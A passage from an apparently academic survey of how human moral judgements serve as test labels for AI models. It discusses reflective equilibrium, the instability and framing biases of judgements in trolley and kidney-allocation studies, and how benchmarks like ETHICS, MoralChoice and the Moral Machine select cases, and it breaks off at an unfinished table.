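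A more modest rule would exclude only judgements that contradict themselves or rest on factual mistakes. If a participant picked B after misreading A's 20 years as 20 months, a researcher can drop the answer without taking a view on how kidneys should be allocated. Racist or sexist judgements may involve no factual mistake, so some philosophers suggest an intermediate rule that rejects a judgement if it conflicts with a much deeper conviction, such as that people have equal moral standing. This rule still relies on a moral view, but the researcher can state it openly and most participants probably share it.

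At the opposite extreme, the philosophers David Lewis and Nelson Goodman would admit every opinion. Lewis treats intuitions and philosophical theories alike as opinions, some firmer or more general than others, and sees the task as making them agree. In his view, if a theory conflicts with what we cannot help thinking once we stop doing philosophy, we have not reached a real equilibrium.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt come close to this position. They grant that a filter saves time and removes obvious errors, but they would rather examine a biased judgement during the process than lose what it might contribute. They would reserve the term "considered judgement" for the judgements that the process produces.

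Suppose a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. makes a hurried choice, swayed by fondness for one patient. An open-door policy admits that choice along with every other judgement. After a night's sleep, the surgeon can reconsider the choice, notice the fondness, and withdraw it. But if a researcher had copied the choice into a dataset, it would stay there. Admitting every judgement is therefore sensible for people who will go on reflecting, but it is a poor way to choose the fixed answers for a test.

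### Brandt's objection

These filters don't solve a more basic problem. In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt pointed out that nobody had given a reason to think that moral beliefs are more credible when people hold them more confidently. Making the beliefs consistent with each other does not obviously help, because consistent beliefs can still be false, like the claims in a novel.

One reply to Brandt, broadly the one Daniels gave, is that justification comes from the process of reaching wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their judgements with rival principles, arguments and background theories. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, objects that this reply avoids the question, and quotes Daniels's admission that it would be good to have "a philosophically satisfactory set of credentials" for the reliability of considered judgements.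 Cloos tries to supply these credentials by bringing back the competent judge and adding three filters to sort good judgements from bad.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in the handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*, also think that the starting points need some credibility of their own. They suggest that a judgement may have a little credibility if the person formed it in a way that doesn't usually mislead people, and that agreement with other judgements can then add to it. On this view, Rawls's conditions matter because competent judges should be at least somewhat reliable. But the conditions help only if they in fact make people reliable, and a person can be wrong about whether they do. Critics cite experiments in which people's moral judgements changed with the wording or order of the cases, and asking people to reflect first seems to have made little difference.

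Kauppinen and Hirvelä's reply seems better for learned models, because testing a model involves no further process that could supply the justification. Brandt's objection does not affect a model that only predicts what people say. But if a hospital wants to follow the model's verdicts, high agreement with the labels should reassure it only to the extent that the judgements behind those labels are justified.

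### Whose judgements

Rawls wrote in 1971 that, for his purposes, only the considered judgements of the reader and the author counted. Someone who tests a model for public use needs judgements from a wider group. One source is a survey like the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which Awad and colleagues asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected more than 40 million data points from around the world. Participants tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also favoured people of high social status and those of a healthy weight.

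Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that policymakers should neither adopt such preferences directly nor ignore them. Awad and colleagues had singled out the three strongest preferences as a basis for discussion, but strength varies by region. In the mainly Asian group of countries, for example, the preference for saving the young was weaker than that for saving people who obey the law. More importantly, some preferences should have no influence however strong they are. One example, which the experiment did not test, is a preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group, which many people probably have.

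Savulescu and colleagues argue that ignoring the public is no safer, because the alternative is moral theory, and theories disagree. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, utilitarians would divert it, some other philosophers would call that wrong, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who have unusual backgrounds and, like the public, are susceptible to framing effects.

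Savulescu and colleagues propose collective reflective equilibrium, in which public attitudes are one input and the aim is to find agreement between attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles. Experts screen the attitudes for bias and weigh them against the principles. Savulescu and colleagues do not claim that survey answers are considered judgements in Rawls's sense, but they think an intuition gains support if people in different cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased. In a later paper, *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums, whose results they find too coarse to capture the reasoning behind people's preferences.

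Critics accept much of this but object to the screening. Many people believe, for example, that preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Fitting this belief into a general theory creates difficulties, and an expert might discard it for that reason. The people who hold it might have given it up too, but they might also have accepted the difficulties and defended their view. Since the expert never asked them, the belief was not fairly tested. The critics would rather put the objections to participants directly, in moderated groups or citizens' panels, and collect the judgements they still hold afterwards.

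They also doubt that wide agreement makes a judgement more considered. People may share a belief because it has survived many challenges, or because nobody has ever challenged it. Present views about animals may be a blind spot of this kind. Savulescu and colleagues' appeal to different cultures partly answers this doubt, since cultures with separate histories are less likely to share a local prejudice. But almost every culture puts humans before animals, and everyone who took part in the Moral Machine was human, so they could share a bias towards their own species.

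Familiarity is more useful, according to the same critics. People who have dealt with a kind of situation have usually discussed it, seen the results of different choices, and changed their minds about some of them. For kidney allocation, this suggests asking dialysis nurses and patients. Rawls's conditions conflict for patients, however. Someone who has spent years on dialysis has the direct experience that sympathetic knowledge requires, but may stand to gain from the policy they recommend.

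Kelly and McGrath argue that it would be absurd to exclude a person of colour's judgement that people of colour deserve equal consideration just because that person has a personal interest in it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer that impartiality only requires people to ask whether they would still agree with a judgement if the matter did not affect them. Researchers can ask dialysis patients this question and compare their answers with those of nurses, who know the illness but are not waiting for a kidney.

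Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, prefers the public's judgements about cases to those of philosophers because the public's are less influenced by commitment to principles. A panel that spends a weekend deliberating about theories of justice may lose this advantage, because its members might start applying a theory to each case, which Rawls ruled out in 1951. It seems best to give participants the facts, the patients' points of view and the main objections, and to leave out the named theories.

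### A checklist for crowdsourced labels

Suppose an online worker earns a few cents for choosing between A and B after reading two lines about each patient. The worker answers once, gives no reasons and goes on to the next pair. The majority's choice becomes the label. The conditions apply to it as follows:

| Condition | Source | Does the label meet it? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts | 1951, 1971 | Partly | Questions about the description |
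| Everyone concerned can put their side | 1951 | No | Design of the survey |
| Nothing to gain or fear | 1951, 1971 | Probably | Payment rules; questions about personal interests |
| Calm and clear-headed | 1971 | Unclear | Time per answer, as a rough guide |
| Wants to judge correctly | 1971 | Unclear | No reliable check |
| Understands the interests at stake | 1951 | Unclear | Questions about relevant experience |
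| Real and familiar case | 1951 | No | Design of the survey; questions about experience |
| Confident | 1951, 1971 | Unclear | Confidence rating |
| Steady over time | 1951, 1971 | Unclear | The same case again later |
| Other competent judges agree | 1951 | Unclear | Count of answers, after screening the judges |
| Did not apply a principle | 1951 | Unclear | Questions afterwards |
| Has supporting reasons | Daniels | Unclear | Request for reasons; response to objections |

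Workers have no stake in who receives a hypothetical kidney, but being paid per answer encourages them to rush. If the researcher also drops workers who often disagree with the majority, a worker can lose income for an honest minority view. Rawls's condition that judges should not suffer for their decisions is meant to prevent this.

Of these conditions, dataset builders most often check agreement, as the ETHICS team did. In 1951 Rawls wanted agreement among competent judges specifically, and in 1971 he dropped the condition. Five workers who each spend four seconds on a story can agree completely without any of them meeting the other conditions.

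Researchers can close many of these gaps easily by asking comprehension questions, paying for time instead of answers, adding a confidence rating, repeating some cases a few weeks later, and showing participants the best argument for each patient before they choose. Questions about principles are less dependable, because people may not know what influenced their judgements, and Rawls expected no better evidence than introspection. It is even harder to test whether participants want to judge correctly. Attention checks catch workers who click at random, but not those who read every word and then pick whichever answer looks respectable.

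## How stable and how biased people's moral judgements are

Rawls wanted considered judgements to be steady over time, but participants in most moral surveys answer each question only once, so nobody knows whether they would give the same answers a week later. A few teams have put the same moral questions to the same people repeatedly. They found that people rarely change their answers to easy cases, but change their answers to hard ones often enough to limit how well any model can predict them.

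### Repeated questions

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which a character can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated whether the character should do it, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 meaning neither. They rated the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise.

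About half of the ratings changed, by two points on average. More importantly, 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that someone who had said the person in the dilemma should act now said the person shouldn't, or the reverse. This rate ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and the typical switch covered more than half the scale. More than half of the participants (54%) switched sides at least once, so a few erratic people were not responsible for the switches.

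People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are about as stable as their answers to other moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between first and second answers to the dilemmas, compared with the 0.44 to 0.82 that earlier researchers had found with other moral questionnaires.

Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions many more times. They recruited 30 people for one study of kidney choices and 82 for another, and asked them to make 60 choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Their results come from the people who gave at least half of the answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers kept swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features so that participants would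 not recognise the pairs.

Response stability is the share of occasions on which a person gives their own most frequent answer, so someone who picks B eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. In the second study, average stability was about 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% for three pairs that divided people. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the divisive pairs, and only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Misclicks probably explain little of this instability, because the second study asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

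Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with far more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and on average those 404 departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. People who come back for several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't, so the general public's answers may be less stable.

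### Which answers change

The best predictor of instability is how close a choice is for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a choice model to each participant's answers and calculated how far apart it placed the two patients in each repeated pair. Among the divisive pairs, people's answers were less stable when this gap was smaller, with a correlation of 0.43. Keswani and colleagues found the same relationship, and also found that answers were more stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other than when the features split four against four.

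The number of features that differ between two patients matters less than whether those differences favour different patients. In one of the pairs with 99% stability, the patients differed in five features, as many as in each of the divisive pairs, but four of the five favoured the same patient.

Boerstler and colleagues found that participants answered more slowly when they departed from their usual answer. On the pair that split people almost evenly, these departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers. This doesn't show that thinking longer makes judgements worse, since a hard choice would both take more time and produce less consistent answers. Haste may still matter for some people. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the most unstable group answered faster than another unstable group.

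Someone who prefers a patient gaining 20 years of life to an otherwise similar patient gaining five has revealed very little about how they weigh years against dependants. Close choices are much more informative about that, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, but people's answers to them are also the least dependable, which is a problem for anyone building a model.

The same team tried to measure whether people's overall way of deciding changes between sessions. In the second study, they trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. A person's way of deciding in one session would therefore seem only slightly closer to their own in another session than to someone else's.

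The comparison is limited evidence because each same-person model learned from only one session, while the models of different people learned from all of a person's sessions, which makes them less erratic. The researchers also simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models trained on separate sessions from the same simulated participant agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Subtracting those 11 percentage points of disagreement from the 20 found between models of the same real person leaves roughly nine that are due to wavering.

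### Changes of mind and noise

Keswani and colleagues separate noise, such as the effects of tiredness, from changes people make after hearing a good argument, because changing an answer for a good reason does not make someone unreliable. A researcher who mistook noise for reflection would overestimate how much reflection changes people's judgements.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round to look for signs of reasoned change. If people had switched sides for a reason, most should have kept their new position. Instead, the odds of switching in the following week were about five times as high for those who had just switched as for those who had not. Overall, 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint that week, which implies that very roughly a third of the earlier switchers and a tenth of the rest switched.

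Suppose that switching is all noise, so that each answer is an independent draw with fixed odds for each person. Half of the people who switched once would then switch again, because their first switch is as likely to have taken them back to their usual answer as away from it. If every change were reasoned and lasting, almost none would switch again. The observed third is closer to the noise figure, but it leaves room for some real changes of mind.

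Other evidence also suggests that few of the switches came from reflection. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about 19% of the switches. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking only weakly predicted who would switch. People may forget or never notice why they changed their minds, so the self-reports are weaker evidence than the third round.

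The evidence on kidney choices is less clear. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups according to whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to successive sessions were stable. The 147 people who were stable in both respects relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a model should follow their later answers. The choices could look the same either way. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects kept using many features and changing how much each counted. They may have been careless, or they may not yet have settled on a view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

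Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that the person may be indifferent. Someone who thinks patients A and B have equally good claims may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their view. An accurate model of this person would rate the two claims equally. The choice still matters to both patients, and a hospital using the model would need a fair way to choose between them.

### The highest score a model could reach

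Inconsistent answers limit any model's score. Suppose a participant picks patient B 86% of the time and patient A otherwise, with no predictable pattern. A model does best by always answering B, which matches 86% of the participant's answers. In general, if a person gives their usual answer with probability p, a perfect model of that person scores p.

It is tempting to estimate this ceiling by asking the person twice and seeing how often the answers agree. But they agree when both are the usual answer, which has probability p × p, or when both are the unusual one, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For p = 0.86 this gives

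p² + (1 − p)² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

So last week's answer predicts this week's only 76% of the time, ten points below the ceiling. A model that scores 80% for this person predicts their answers better than their own earlier answer does, but it can do that without special moral insight, by learning the person's usual answer and ignoring the wavering.

The difference between the two measures also matters when comparing studies. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of ratings switched sides between two occasions, while for the divisive kidney pairs, about 14% of answers departed from a person's usual one. If two answers differ 14% of the time, the ceiling is about 92% when everyone is equally consistent, but 86% when some people answer at random and the rest never waver. So although the two figures look the same, the divisive kidney choices were probably less stable than the dilemmas.

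The maximum possible accuracy of a model of one person differs from that of a model of everybody. In one of the pairs Boerstler and colleagues used, the first patient would gain 25 years and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. Participants chose the first patient 63% of the time, so a model that gave the same answer for everybody could match at most 63% of the choices on this pair.

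If every participant had wavered in those proportions, average stability would have been close to 63%. If 63% of people had always chosen the first patient and the others never had, it would have been 100%. It was in fact 86%, so the split came mostly from lasting disagreement between people. A separate model for each person could therefore reach 86% on this pair, but a single model that gives everybody the same verdict could not get above 63%. The best possible scores for this pair are:

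| What predicts the answer | What it has to match | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A model of one person | One answer from that person | 86% on average |
| The person's own answer on another day | One answer from that person | About 80% on average |
| One model for everybody | One answer from a random person | 63% |
| One model for everybody | The majority among five random people | 74% |
| One model for everybody | The majority in a very large group | 100% |

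(The second row is higher than the 76% above because people differ in how consistent they are. Very stable people raise the average by more than unstable people lower it.)

A score of 63% on this pair could therefore be perfect for one model and poor for another. The last row also shows that using a majority label removes the ceiling because it discards the disagreement, so a model can agree with the majority every time and still contradict more than a third of the individual answers.

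Researchers can easily set the personal ceiling too high by repeating a case too few times. They use the same answers to identify a person's usual answer and to measure stability, and they count whichever answer comes up more often as the usual one. Measured stability can therefore never fall below 50%, and after a single answer it is always 100%. Someone who tosses a coin every time will appear 75% stable on average after two answers, 66% after six and 59% after 20. The error is small for people who seldom waver. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will appear 88% stable on average after two answers. One remedy is to identify the usual answer from some of the sessions and measure stability in the others.

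Keswani and colleagues trained models on their participants' choices, tested them on held-out choices, and found that they predicted unstable participants less accurately. For neural networks trained on one person each, the error rate was 16 points higher in the group that was unstable in both respects than in the group that was stable in both. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on many people's answers together, the difference was five points. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because the ceiling on accuracy is lower for unstable people. But in three of the four comparisons, the error rate for the most unstable group also rose with the time since training. These people's priorities therefore seem to have drifted as well, since noise alone would have kept the error rate constant.

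### Order and framing

A person can give the same answer every time and still be biased. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed each participant the dilemmas in the same order in both of the first two rounds. If seeing one dilemma first influenced a person's view of the next, it probably did so both times, and the bias would have made the answers look more stable. To detect this kind of bias, researchers have to change something that should make no difference, such as the order, and compare the answers.

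In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everybody judged a version of the trolley problem in which throwing a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and another in which somebody stops the boxcar by either pushing a hiker into its path or pulling a lever that drops a person onto the track. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

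The switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 meant "neither good nor bad", the order moved the average from one side of neutral to the other. People who judged the switch first were also less likely to give it the same rating as the push (24%) than people who judged the push first (45%). Order affected philosophers as much as everyone else.

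The participants then chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read the same outcomes described by the number who would die. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description gave the number saved, and 79% chose it when the description gave the number who would die. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

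These effects could be rational if, as the psychologist David Mandel has suggested, people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The certain option would then be better in the "saved" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing, who presumably know that the numbers are exact, should in that case have been less affected, but they were not. Participants also judged a second disaster with the opposite wording, and their answers stayed closer to the answers people gave under the first wording. If they had only been reading the words literally, the second wording should have had its full effect.

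In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), Horne and Livengood argue more broadly that the usual inference from order effects to unreliability leads to an untenable conclusion on any plausible reading. Part of the difficulty is that people can learn something from one case that bears on the next. Someone who has just thought about pushing a hiker may notice for the first time that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. It would be odd to call this a bias, and a rule against ever letting earlier cases affect later judgements would forbid most learning.

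The order of the trolley cases may affect people's ratings because they learn from seeing another case, and participants who judged the switch first had not yet seen the other one. A researcher could test this explanation by letting people revise both ratings after seeing both cases. If the order still made a difference, learning would be a much less convincing explanation. Learning also seems less likely to explain the effect of changing the wording between "saved" and "die", since it is hard to see what people could learn from that change.

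The evidence for some well-known biases is weaker. In one experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often" and then told them about Dan, a student representative who "often picks" popular topics for discussion. About a third of them found something wrong with Dan's behaviour. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal online review of such experiments, concludes that the evidence does not support the claim that disgust or cleanliness affects moral judgement. Several replications failed, and the pattern of published results suggests that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The review finds some of the same problem with order effects but judges that they are probably real, at least for borderline cases.

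Some philosophers have defended moral judgement on the ground that an average rating can change without many people changing sides. According to the review, however, even a 20% chance of switching from approval to disapproval is not small. The degree of approval can matter too, because many real decisions are between two options that both seem wrong, and a slight shift in how bad each one seems can determine which is chosen.

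### Expertise, reflection and clear cases

To encourage careful judgement, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39%, against 54% without the instructions), so thinking longer did change some answers. But order and wording affected their answers just as much.

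Expertise in ethics did not reduce the effect of order either. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were too few specialists to show that they were more biased than their colleagues, but nothing suggests that they were less biased. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment.

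General principles may be somewhat more robust, but the evidence is mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after judging cases in one order, and 46% after judging them in another. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no clear difference. But philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm somebody face to face did depend on whether they had just read about pushing a person or dropping one.

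Against this, Jennifer Wright argues in *On intuitional stability* (2010) that people's judgements about particular cases are often stable, and that people can tell which ones are stable. If so, a researcher could ask participants how sure they are and trust the confident answers. Wright's evidence comes from two studies, and *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists only 30 people in each group for the second.

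These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can have a settled opinion about a famous problem without finding a particular case clear. The switch case is close to the borderline for many people, whatever they think of the wider debate, and its rating moved by one point. The rating for the push, which most people think is wrong, moved by only 0.3. The kidney studies show the same contrast, with judgements 99% stable on the pairs that nearly everyone found easy. So the clarity of a case seems to do more to keep judgements stable than the judge's expertise or an extra half-minute of thought.

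Other safeguards may work better than telling people to reflect. A researcher can show each order or wording to half of the participants, and treat a label as doubtful if the majority judgement differs between the two halves. Spelling out every outcome, including how many people would live and die under each option, may also help. In studies outside ethics, framing effects have sometimes disappeared once people had the full description.

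### Singer's evolutionary argument

Changing the order or wording of a case will not reveal a bias that affects everybody in every version of it. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks many common moral intuitions reflect such biases. His main example is that most people would throw the switch in one trolley case but would not push somebody onto the track in the other.

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, draws on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered personal violence such as pushing. The few who approved of such acts also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer argues that humans evolved a strong emotional response to this kind of violence because our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could only hurt each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling.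 Railway switches are far too recent for humans to have evolved a similar response to using them.

Singer then argues that it makes no moral difference whether somebody was killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. He concludes that there is little point in searching for a principle to justify the different verdicts, or in building a moral theory to match judgements with this kind of origin. He accepts that wide reflective equilibrium could take his argument into account and reject these judgements. But he says that if the method can reject any judgement at all, it becomes "close to vacuous", because the judgements then hardly constrain the theory.

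In *Fresh Air?*, Folke Tersman (2007) argues that Singer's argument proves either less or more than Singer wants. Tersman first points out that "explaining" a belief can mean explaining why somebody holds it or why it is true. Schooling might explain why somebody believes that the Earth is round, but we need physics to explain why it is round. Singer explains why people believe that pushing is worse, which leaves open whether it is worse, and why.

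The more limited version of the argument is that emotion distorts some moral judgements. Tersman finds the evidence for this weak, partly because a person may need empathy to see what is at stake for others. Even if emotion does distort some judgements, somebody seeking reflective equilibrium can drop those and keep the rest, as they would with any judgement they had a specific reason to distrust. Dropping them does not make the method vacuous.

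The more ambitious version starts from the idea that we trust an observation because the best explanation of our making it is usually that it is true. If evolution fully explains why people condemn the push, whether or not it is wrong, then their condemnation is no evidence that it is wrong. Tersman considers this the better argument, but thinks it leads to a general scepticism about intuitions, and from there to scepticism about rational argument in ethics, whichever theory of justification one accepts. That would also be a problem for Singer, who needs some moral starting point, such as that five deaths are worse than one. Singer suggests that more reasoned judgements might escape this scepticism, but he then has to show that they don't also depend on intuitions with an evolutionary history.

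Tersman's reply seems right about the method, but it leaves open whether a particular judgement has a distorted source. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley ratings provide some evidence on this. On average, people rated pushing a person 5.3, dropping one through a trapdoor with a lever 4.5, and using the switch 3.7, where higher is worse. Physical contact therefore seems to account for about half of the gap between the push and the switch, which fits Singer's explanation. But a lever-operated trapdoor is about as far from Stone Age violence as a railway switch is, and people still rated using it 0.8 points worse than the switch.

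## How sets of test cases are chosen

People judge clear moral cases much more consistently than close ones. Clear cases therefore give a test more reliable labels, but even a poor model may get them right. Researchers have differed in which cases they choose, so a score of 90% means different things on different test sets.

### Everyday cases with near-unanimous answers

ETHICS, a dataset of very short stories about right and wrong, is the best-known set of clear cases. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a short story only if at least four of five workers agreed about it. They kept a longer Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. They also set aside about 1,000 contentious cases.

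The four-out-of-five rule is more lenient than it sounds. Imagine a story on which 55% of all workers would give one verdict and 45% the other, like the choice between patients A and B. The chance that at least four of five random workers agree, one way or the other, is

(0.55⁵ + 5 · 0.55⁴ · 0.45) + (0.45⁵ + 5 · 0.45⁴ · 0.55) ≈ 0.26 + 0.13 = 0.39

So the story would pass about two times in five, and a third of those times it would be labelled with the minority's verdict. ETHICS is probably cleaner than this suggests, because its writers were trying to produce clear cases, so few divisive stories would have reached the filter. The rule for Reddit posts is much stricter. A post on which 85% of potential voters agree would almost never reach 95% agreement among 100 votes.

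Hendrycks and colleagues also made a harder half of the test set with an adversarial filter, which removes cases that other trained models answer easily, since a single word may give the answer away. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, scored 90.4% on the ordinary half and 63.4% on the harder one, where guessing would score 50%. A simple baseline that only averages the words in a story fell from 62.9% to 44.0%, evidently because the filter had removed so many verbal clues that the remaining ones tended to suggest the wrong answer. GPT-3 fell much less, from 73.3% to 66.0%. The harder half is therefore harder for certain kinds of model, but there is no evidence that people would find its moral questions more difficult.

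*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 language models using MoralChoice, which also includes a set of clear cases. The researchers told GPT-4 to make the right choice obvious, and it wrote 1,142 scenarios, each with one action that follows a moral rule and one that breaks it. The researchers then removed duplicates and incoherent cases, and three annotators voted out the ambiguous ones, which left 687. Some of these are almost too easy, such as one in which a surgeon can either follow the procedures or make a critical mistake during the operation, which people don't normally choose to do.

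A high score on uncontroversial cases means that a model has learned the moral conventions that nearly everybody around the labellers shares. People elsewhere may share these conventions fairly widely. Annotators in India consulted by Hendrycks and colleagues agreed with the ETHICS labels 93.9% of the time, although the team had chosen those cases for being uncontroversial. A model that fails such a test is unfit for most purposes, but a pass is little evidence of how the model would decide who should receive a donated kidney.

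### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online experiment about driverless cars whose cases were not selected for agreement. A program generated crashes that varied in nine respects, including the number of people at risk, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors to the website chose who should be spared in 13 crashes per session. The design leaves out uncertainty, since visitors always know who will die under each choice.

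The researchers used these choices to measure how strongly people favour each group. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for the young than for the elderly, which corresponds to a split of roughly 75–25. A model could be asked to reproduce both the direction and the size of each preference. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab, a philosophy group at the Australian National University, describes a test of 52 language models in which Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) found that models tended to exaggerate people's preferences. Where people showed a gap of about 60 points, or 80–20, GPT-4 favoured the same side by more than 90 points, or at least 95–5, and so left out most of the disagreement among people.

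A model that reproduced every gap would match the people who chose to visit the website, who were not a random sample of any population. It might also be unusable. In 2017 a German government commission proposed that driverless cars should not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues note that this conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in their data.

MoralChoice includes 680 "high-ambiguity" scenarios, in which both actions may be wrong. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios by hand, ten for each of Bernard Gert's moral rules, and had an earlier OpenAI model generate 2,000 more in the same style. They then removed duplicates, incoherent scenarios and those they judged not ambiguous enough. They did not measure whether people split 50–50 or 80–20 on a case like the mother's.

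Most of the 28 models were uncertain on these scenarios, as Scherrer and colleagues had expected, but a model that picked at random would also look perfectly uncertain. Seven models, including GPT-4, favoured one option by about 80–20 on average, and GPT-4 and three others strongly preferred to refuse the mother's request. Without human answers, there is no way to tell whether these models were overconfident or had learned a preference that most people share.

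### Disputes judged by online vote

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 of these posts and lists the five possible verdicts: the writer, the other party, both, neither, or not enough information. The posts average 2,158 characters, compared with 57 for the paper's cases from Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi. The conflicts in the posts are real and mostly familiar, as Rawls (1951) wanted test cases to be.

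A test set drawn from the forum depends heavily on which posts the researcher discards. ETHICS keeps only posts with 95% agreement, which makes the forum another source of clear cases. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) instead gave seven models more than 10,000 of the forum's dilemmas. According to MINT Lab, Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9%. These figures imply that the two models gave the same verdict in at most about 34% of cases. Both models are old, but the result shows how much models can disagree about messy disputes.

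A model that scores well on these posts can predict how the forum's regulars vote after hearing from only one party. The other party never gets to answer, so the labels don't meet one of Rawls's conditions, even when thousands of people vote. Voters can also read each other's comments before voting, so a 95% majority is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged separately.

### Cases on which ethicists agree

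Researchers who distrust the judgements of crowds can ask experts instead. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) built a program that learns a moral principle from cases an ethicist has decided. In one case, a car can take control from its driver, who is speeding with a hospital set as the destination. The ethicist says the car should not intervene. The program uses numbers to describe how far each option fulfils or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting the driver's autonomy. It then looks for the most general rule that supports every choice the ethicist made and none of the opposite ones.

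To check the results, the Andersons devised an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers match those of ethicists. They put 28 questions to five ethicists, about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and on every question most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

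The 88% figure overstates agreement for two reasons. One of the five respondents was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. More seriously, the program had learned from the cases in 60% of the questions, so those questions did not test it on new cases. Anderson and Anderson also expected a better result if they reworded the questions to emphasise the ethical features. That might well raise agreement, but partly because the wording would tell respondents which features to consider.

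The Andersons think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This is a good reason to test on agreed cases, because a machine that never acts on contested cases doesn't need to get them right. But it does have to recognise them, and a test made only of agreed cases cannot check whether it does. Agreement among a panel of five ethicists is also weak evidence that a question is settled, since experts in ethics are as easily swayed as other people by the order in which cases are presented.

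### What an agreement filter removes

All the filters above trade one problem for another, as an invented test of 100 cases shows. On 60 clear cases, 97% of people agree. Another 30 cases divide people 65–35. On the last ten, 95% of people agree, but only because they share a prejudice that they would give up on reflection. The test compares the verdicts of three models, X, Y and Z, with the majority's. X and Y reproduce the prejudice, but Z does not. On the divisive cases, X and Z predict the majority's verdict well, while Y does no better than chance.

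| Cases | Number | Agreement | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
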